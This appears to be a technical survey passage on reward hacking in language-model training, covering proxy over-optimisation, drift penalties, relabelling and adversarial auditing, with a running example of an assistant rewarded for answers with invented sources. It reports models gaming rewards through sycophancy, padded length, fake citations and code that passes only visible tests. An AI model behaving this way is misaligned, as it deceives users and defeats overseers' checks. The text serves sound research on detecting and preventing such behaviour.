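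Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when different values of it fit the data equally well. Choosing between those values requires a further assumption. One option is to assume that the judge is right until a label contradicts it, as in the derivation of RRM. Other options are to assume that unlabelled answers are average, or that similar answers deserve similar rewards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove how little a policy can gain without such similarity. In their model, the true reward of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the expected reward of every other response stays at $\mu$ whatever the labels are. Any expected gain must therefore come from the responses in the comparisons.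 If $a$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question, and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain over $\mu$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2aM)\}}$$

Moving further from the starting policy than $K \approx \log(aM)$ brings little or no benefit. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the example, where a hundredfold increase in labels allowed only about twice as much training.

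In this model, the ideal use of the labels leads to a plateau rather than a decline, because unlabelled responses get the average score. If C's corrected reward were the assistant's average of 0.65, A and B would still score higher. The harm in the example comes from leaving an unlabelled response's score too high.

### When extrapolation works

Real answers have features in common, so labels for some can provide information about others. Aouad and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. They trained reward models on responses to 1,000 questions and tested them on 128 others. None of the tested responses had a label, yet choosing the highest-scoring ones raised the true reward. This is fairly mild extrapolation, since the same model wrote all the responses.

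Extrapolation could also help the assistant. Suppose a network uses two features of each answer, whether it is long and whether its content is sound, and learns a correction that adds their effects. The labels for A, B and D then imply a correction of −0.10 for a short, unsound answer, with 0.20 added if the content is sound and 0.20 subtracted if the answer is long. C is long and unsound, so its correction is −0.30 and its corrected reward is 0.65. That is still far too high, but B now ranks above C, even though no expert has seen a C.

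A network that learned the true reward directly from the same labels would do even better. It would learn that sound content adds 0.70 and length adds nothing, so it would predict C's true reward of 0.10 exactly. The proxy is a poor starting point here because its error on C isn't the sum of its errors on length and soundness.

Both results require a network that can recognise C's content as unsound. If the network can't distinguish invented sources from real ones, C looks like B and gets the same correction of −0.10. C's reward is then 0.85, and C ranks first again.

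The labelled answers must also vary in length independently of soundness. If experts had seen only B and D, every sound answer would be long and every unsound one short. A reward for soundness and a reward for length would then fit the labels equally well, but the first predicts 0.10 for C and the second 0.80. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem, in which strong correlations between features in the labelled data can cause the reward model to overfit severely and fail when the answers change. Data from several environments can help separate the features, as the short, correct answers of type A do here. Network capacity may matter too, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

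### How the true reward rises and falls

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is *best-of-N* sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no training, and a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. For the assistant, the method picks a C whenever at least one of the $N$ answers is a C. This happens with both the judge's scores and the incompletely corrected ones.

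| $N$ | Share of C among chosen answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 24 | 21% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.10 |

As in the idealised run, stronger optimisation first removes D and then mostly finds more Cs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

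Gao and colleagues were the first to measure such curves systematically for language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels and served as proxies. As the optimisation became stronger, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

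$$G_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$N$ gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

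Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall on their own. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward still brings

$$\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(r) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward on average. Noise makes the curve flatter but never turns it downwards. A decline requires errors of another kind, such as a group of bad answers with top scores, and an optimiser that finds those answers. Exact policy gradient, for example, was extremely slow to find C.

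### More labels and noisier labels

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to a higher true reward and less over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed that the highest true reward best-of-$N$ reaches is linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They tested this by varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and measure the true reward. The results followed the predicted line. For their smallest reward model, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

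A line in $\log M$ fitted that model almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the larger models clearly favoured the square root. Either way, returns diminish quickly. From 600 to 300,000 labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40%. The trend persisted when noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. These fits describe the height of the peak, not its distance from the starting policy. The advice to let the KL divergence grow like $\log M$ comes from the theory, not from a test in reinforcement learning.

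Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences, with noise in either none or 25% of the labels, and ran best-of-$N$ on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer labels. Label noise can increase hacking because a trained reward model repeats the errors it learned from the labels, which turns their noise into bias.

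More labels did not always delay the turning point. In some runs, the true reward fell from the beginning, and in others, with noisy labels, it fell or stayed flat before rising at large $N$. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that errors may appear early when a reward model is trained on many labels, while a model trained on few labels may first produce a misleading gain. They also prove that, for best-of-$N$ and related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true reward to rise throughout.

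### Where the labels lie

If coverage matters, moving the labels should change the result even when their number stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. Both responses came from a good model in one version and from a better model in the other. They then trained a policy on each version's rubrics. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat a stronger model's.

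| Responses used to refine the rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

With one pair each, the better responses led to higher win rates in all four columns, though the difference on LMArena prompts was tiny. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1.

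Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy, which weights each answer by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's answers score above 0.9. The proxy's errors in that range matter far more than its errors at lower scores, but few of the starting policy's answers are good enough to reveal them. The theory assumes that the proxy score depends only on the true reward. This excludes judges like the assistant's, which gives C 0.95 and D 0.20 although both deserve 0.10. For such a judge, labels on excellent answers alone would not be enough, because some of the answers with top scores are bad.

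*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Adding more low-scoring responses to the comparisons made reward models more accurate, while adding more high-scoring ones made them clearly less accurate. But this experiment trained no policy and measured accuracy on a fixed test set. The rejected responses in that set had an average score of about 15 and the preferred ones about 25, so distinguishing between excellent responses helped little. The two results are compatible if labels help most on the kinds of responses the reward model will have to score, which are the test responses in this experiment and whatever the policy comes to produce in training.

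Learned simulators provide a clearer case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* compared two ways of using a million steps in a real environment (here a standard physics simulation). One collected data where the learned simulator was most wrong, and the other used a policy that tried to earn reward. New policies were then trained only in the learned simulators. Policies trained in the first method's simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in the second's failed in three. The two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so where the data was collected may not explain the whole difference. A separate test on a simulated pendulum showed that average accuracy can mislead. The targeted method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive regions from 0.178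 to 0.081.

Targeting known errors may still not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on an external counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. They listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to overrate, built about 15,000 comparisons in which the response showing such a behaviour lost, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the behaviours it exploited were mostly different.

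This fits the argument closely, since the new labels apparently helped in the cases they covered and the policy moved to cases they didn't cover. Neither effect was visible on the usual test set, where the retrained model's accuracy hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. However, no psychologist labelled the new comparisons. The preferred response only had to show none of the listed behaviours and score well under the original reward model, so the new labels could have passed on some of that model's other errors.

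### Rare, new and unjudgeable behaviour

True labels can be missing for different reasons. C is rare at the start but does occur, so a larger sample of the starting policy's answers would find it. Other behaviour is practically absent at the start. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In their creative writing experiment, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Labelling the starting policy's answers would be a very inefficient way to find such habits, because nobody knows in advance which of many rare habits training will reinforce.

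A label for a single reply might not reveal these habits even after they appear. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless. The problem is that most replies begin that way, which an expert who sees only one at a time can't observe. Baldo and colleagues also trained on conversations of up to four replies, where the reward model's input included earlier replies, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

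Finally, some behaviour may be common but have no reliable label because experts can't judge it. If the assistant's experts don't look sources up, they may give C the same 0.80 as B. Even a thousand labels for C would then not train the policy to avoid it. A more thorough check, where one exists, can solve this but costs more per label. In other fields, the experts may not share a standard. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. The curves measured by Gao, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues exclude this problem by design, since the reward model that supplied the labels was also used to measure success.

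## Limiting the policy's drift and moving the labels to it

To keep a policy away from behaviour that the proxy overrates and no true label covers, the trainer can either limit how far the policy moves from behaviour where the proxy's quality is known, or keep collecting true labels on the policy's behaviour as it changes.

### Measuring drift

Language model training usually measures drift by the KL divergence between the action probabilities of two policies. *Correlated Proxies* looks at where those actions lead as well. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

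$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The assistant gives one answer per episode, so its occupancy measure is the probability of each answer.

The *chi-squared divergence* compares these shares with those of the reference policy:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

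The reference is the assistant's starting policy. A policy that always gives B (long, correct answers) gives it 2.56 times as often as the reference does, so its chi-squared divergence is 1.56 and its KL divergence is 0.94. A policy that always gives C (long answers with invented sources) gives it 100 times as often, so its chi-squared divergence is 99 and its KL divergence is 4.6. The always-C policy is therefore about five times as far from the reference as the always-B policy by KL, and 63 times as far by chi-squared.

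### A lower bound on the true gain

Let $\rho > 0$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's occupancy measure, and let $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ be their standard deviations there. $J$ now stands for the average reward over a policy's occupancy measure, which is its discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* covers every policy $\pi$ that never takes an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it:

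$$\frac{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_p(\pi)-J_p(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_p} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. It then subtracts $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy, leaving the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. This remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the product of this variance and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come with a gain in true reward.

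For the assistant, $\rho = 0.894$, $\sigma_p = 0.257$ and $\sigma_r = 0.285$.

| | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain, in standard deviations | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.56 | 99 |
| Square-root term | 0.56 | 4.46 |
| Lower bound on the change in true reward | +0.09 | −1.09 |
| Actual change in true reward | +0.15 | −0.55 |

The theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.09 for B, whose actual gain is 0.15. For C, it allows a loss twice as large as the actual one, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

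A trainer can also look for the policy with the highest lower bound on gain. In this example, that policy answers A (short, correct) 22% of the time, B 76% and C 2.3%, and never answers D (short, wrong). Its guaranteed gain is 0.10 and its actual gain is 0.13. C's share only slightly more than doubles, although the judge still gives C the highest score.

This protection doesn't depend on a true label for C. If 100 labels from the starting policy included no C, the trainer would estimate a correlation of about 0.94 and use a weaker penalty, but C's share would still be only 3.2%. Reducing the penalty tenfold would raise that share to 8%. In the DPO example, reducing the KL penalty by the same factor raised C's share from 4% to 79%.

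The factor $1/\rho$ might suggest that worse proxies give better guarantees, but they don't. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the lower bound, in standard deviations of true reward, is at most

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The fraction is 0.62 for the assistant's judge and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3. There may also be no guaranteed gain. For every correlation between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a task in which the lower bound is never above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards using only actions that the reference policy also takes.

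### Penalising occupancies in practice

Removing the constants from the lower bound leaves an objective that the trainer can maximise without observing the true reward:

$$J_p(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_p\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

In complex tasks, the occupancy measures cannot be calculated directly, so the method, called ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. ORPO uses that network's output to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and subtracts an amount proportional to this estimate from the proxy reward at each step.

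The insulin task shows why a penalty on action probabilities isn't enough. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy stays close to it in every decision, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty stays small even though the two policies have very different occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a general lower bound on the true gain.

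The experiments used the same five tasks on which the paper tested its definition. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
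| KL on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| KL on occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The two occupancy rows use states and actions together. For the language model, they are equivalent to penalties on action probabilities because each episode is a single answer.

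In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from switching to occupancies, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. In the tomato grid, chi-squared mattered more. It also worked over a wider range of penalty weights, which is useful when true labels are too few to pick the weight precisely. The experimenters used the true reward to pick the best weight for each method. A trainer with few true labels could do this only roughly, so the table is too favourable in this respect.

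The chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score.

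After rescaling, every such reward is $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. In the worst case, this uncorrelated part is lowest wherever the policy has increased its occupancy for reasons other than the proxy. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the smallest possible change in true reward is

$$\sigma_r\left(\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - g^2}\right)$$

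This is the exact minimum over the whole set, so it is never below the bound from *Correlated Proxies*. It guarantees a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.09 for an assistant that always answers B, and allows a loss of 1.00 for one that always answers C.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with ORPO on the same five tasks. The table gives rewards in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero. The worst-case figures exclude states and actions that the experimenters found the reference policy never visits.

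| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Caution reduced the true gain by about a quarter in the traffic and tomato tasks and by about a third for the language model. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the cautious policy earned more true reward. Part of the improvement in the worst case came from longer training of the network that estimates occupancy ratios. ORPO with the same extra training reached −13,500 in the traffic task and −8.8 in the glucose task.

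All the worst cases are negative, however, while the reference policy's worst case is exactly zero, so worst-case training did worse than no training on the measure it was supposed to maximise. One possible reason is that the trained networks couldn't reproduce the reference policy closely enough. The true reward rose in all five tasks, but the theorem guarantees none of these gains.

The method also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case result, without using the true reward. The trained policies earned more true reward than the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic, and only at 0.7 or more in the pandemic task. A lower value should make the policy more cautious and keep it near the reference policy, so the failures at low values again point to problems with the optimisation.

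When some true labels are available, Liu and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the correlation and taking the lower end of its confidence interval. This helps less when the labels miss rare behaviour. If 100 labels for the assistant included no C, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.91, still above the real correlation of 0.89.

Knowing more about the true reward reduces the performance lost to caution. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. It earned 16.5 in traffic, almost as much as ORPO, and 3.7 in the pandemic task, more than either of the other methods. Its worst-case results under this assumption were 0.20 and 0.65, but they fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the features of the actual true reward, some of which were missing during training.

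### Relabelling in rounds

A policy that has to stay near old behaviour can't improve much if better behaviour lies further away. To go there safely, the trainer needs true labels for what the policy does now. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the usual way of getting them for language models, which repeats four steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses.
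2. A judge says which response in each pair is better.
3. The trainer fits a new reward model to the labels.
4. The trainer optimises a policy for that reward model.

The experiment had four rounds, each with labels for 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, the proxies had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

After one round, over-optimisation was severe, and the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds, with each new policy starting from the original one, the true reward stayed positive even at that divergence. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels also did much better than the one from the first round, with the same number of labels, so the improvement came partly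 from where the labels were.

The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Within each round, the distributions of proxy and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far from the newly labelled responses. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one, at least with the small models. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or using the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling all the labels.

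Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. As with a faded proxy, a better reward does not by itself undo what the policy learned from a worse one. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs.

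### Searching for a simulator's errors

Relabelling finds whatever the policy happens to exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* describes a way to search for a simulator's errors deliberately. For every state and action, let $e(s,a)$ be the distance between the real and the simulated distribution of next states. Let $V_\pi$ and $\hat V_\pi$ be a policy's discounted return in reality and in the simulator. If nearby states have similar values, with $L$ as the limit on how fast values change, then

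$$\max_\pi |V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \;\le\; \gamma L\,\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation on the right is over behaviour in the real environment. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error. A policy that solves it goes where the simulator is most wrong, and those are the places where new data are most useful. This leads to a loop:

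1. A critic network learns to detect differences between real and simulated outcomes.
2. The trainer updates the simulator to reduce these differences.
3. A data-collecting policy earns reward for reaching places where the critic still finds large errors.
4. The new data join the training set, and the loop starts again.

In one illustration, an agent crosses a plane through a narrow gap with a strong wind. A random policy collected little data in the gap, so the first simulator modeled the wind incorrectly. The critic identified this region, the next rounds collected data there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

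The paper gives two guarantees for the loop. The first bounds the averaged simulator's error by $\gamma L\kappa$ times the critic's average loss, plus a term for the critic's own limitations. It assumes that the data in every round already cover all relevant policies with the same constant $\kappa$, but such coverage is much of what the loop is meant to achieve. The second shows that a regularised version of the game approaches an equilibrium if both sides learn well enough on average. The simulator may still be inaccurate at equilibrium, since the available networks may be unable to represent the real environment.

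The accuracy of the result was tested on five simulated control tasks. The initial data deliberately included little from regions where small errors matter most, such as contact with the ground. The loop reduced the error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on the initial data. Ordinary training received no additional data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more data and how much came from where that data was collected.

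Giving the new data too much weight made the results worse and less consistent. In one task, the final error in the sensitive regions was 0.077 when each new example could count up to three times as much as an ordinary one. When it could count up to ten times as much, the error was 0.119 and varied much more between runs. Ordinary training had an error of 0.140.

The paper applies the same scheme to reward models, where it becomes the relabelling loop again. The simulator experiments don't show how well this works. A robot can measure its simulator's error by acting and observing what happens, but measuring a reward model's error requires an expert each time. In addition, a policy that maximises the reward model will mainly find what the model overrates, whereas one that seeks errors would also find what the model underrates.

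### Auditing a reward model

A trainer can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before the real training begins. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses two models for this. A "Hacker" is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. An "Auditor" is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $a$ that a response is genuinely good. The two train against each other, and a store of exploits that the Auditor missed earlier keeps it from forgetting them.

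The Auditor's good examples are responses that people preferred and that the experimenters also checked with task-specific measures. Its bad examples are Hacker responses that score well above the preferred response and differ from it in an unusual way inside the reward model. The method selects these examples by a formula, without new human labels.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

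$$R = \hat r\, a^k$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is usually 2 or 3. In tests on responses with similarly high scores, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. If it did as well on the assistant's answers, $k = 2$ would reduce B's reward from 0.90 to 0.71 and C's from 0.95 to 0.04. The formula works only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

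Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), unnecessary length, and programs that pass visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length in tokens | Gamed tests | Solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
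| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor greatly reduced all three problems with almost no loss of helpfulness, whereas the KL penalty lowered helpfulness by nine points and reduced sycophancy less.

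The fourth row used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model once. One explanation for the Auditor's advantage over this retrained model is that the reward model's activations contain information that its final score discards. On the same high-scoring responses, the average scores of genuine answers and exploits were 0.91 and 0.89. Beigi and colleagues instead say that a retrained model is a one-time repair, while the Auditor checks responses throughout training. Their explanation is less likely because the Auditor is also fixed during that stage, and a retrained reward model scores every response too.

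An Auditor works best against the kinds of exploit its Hacker found. One trained on sycophancy also detected unnecessary length fairly well, and vice versa. Auditors transferred poorly to and from gamed tests, ranking a genuine response above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time (chance is 50%). Even among familiar exploits, they missed 5% to 9%, and the policy could shift towards those during a long training run. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, and Beigi and colleagues note that it may not catch failures that come from the preference data.

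### What each defence requires

How well limiting drift works depends on how good the reference policy is. The guarantee is relative to that policy's true reward and doesn't cover good behaviour the policy never shows. In the pandemic task, the best of the six penalties that *Correlated Proxies* tested raised the true reward only from −12.26 to −10.24, whereas training on the true reward reached −2.65. The advantage of limiting drift is that the trainer needs true labels only for the reference policy, to estimate the proxy's correlation with the true reward, and can collect them all before training.

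As the policy changes, relabelling can cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Like PBRR's comparisons, though, it depends on experts who can judge that behaviour.

The labels also have to arrive in time. Suppose that none of the 100 labelled answers was C, and the assistant trains on the incompletely corrected reward. In the idealised training run, its true reward falls below the starting level after about 20 steps. If experts check ten answers after each of steps 5, 10 and 15, they have an 86% chance of seeing at least one C, and the true reward at step 15 is still 0.73. Getting the same chance from the starting policy's answers would take about 190 labels. If the results take 30 steps to come back, half of the answers will be C before anyone knows.

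Each defence makes the other's requirements easier to meet. The policy with the highest guaranteed gain has a true reward of 0.78 and gives C 2.3% of the time. Labelling about 130 of its answers at random would give a 95% chance of including a C, compared with 300 answers from the starting policy. The trainer could wait for these labels without the policy getting worse. Choosing which answers to check, as CARE does with mathematics questions, could reduce the number further. Once the labels have corrected the judge's score for C, the trainer can measure the correlation again and let the policy move further.
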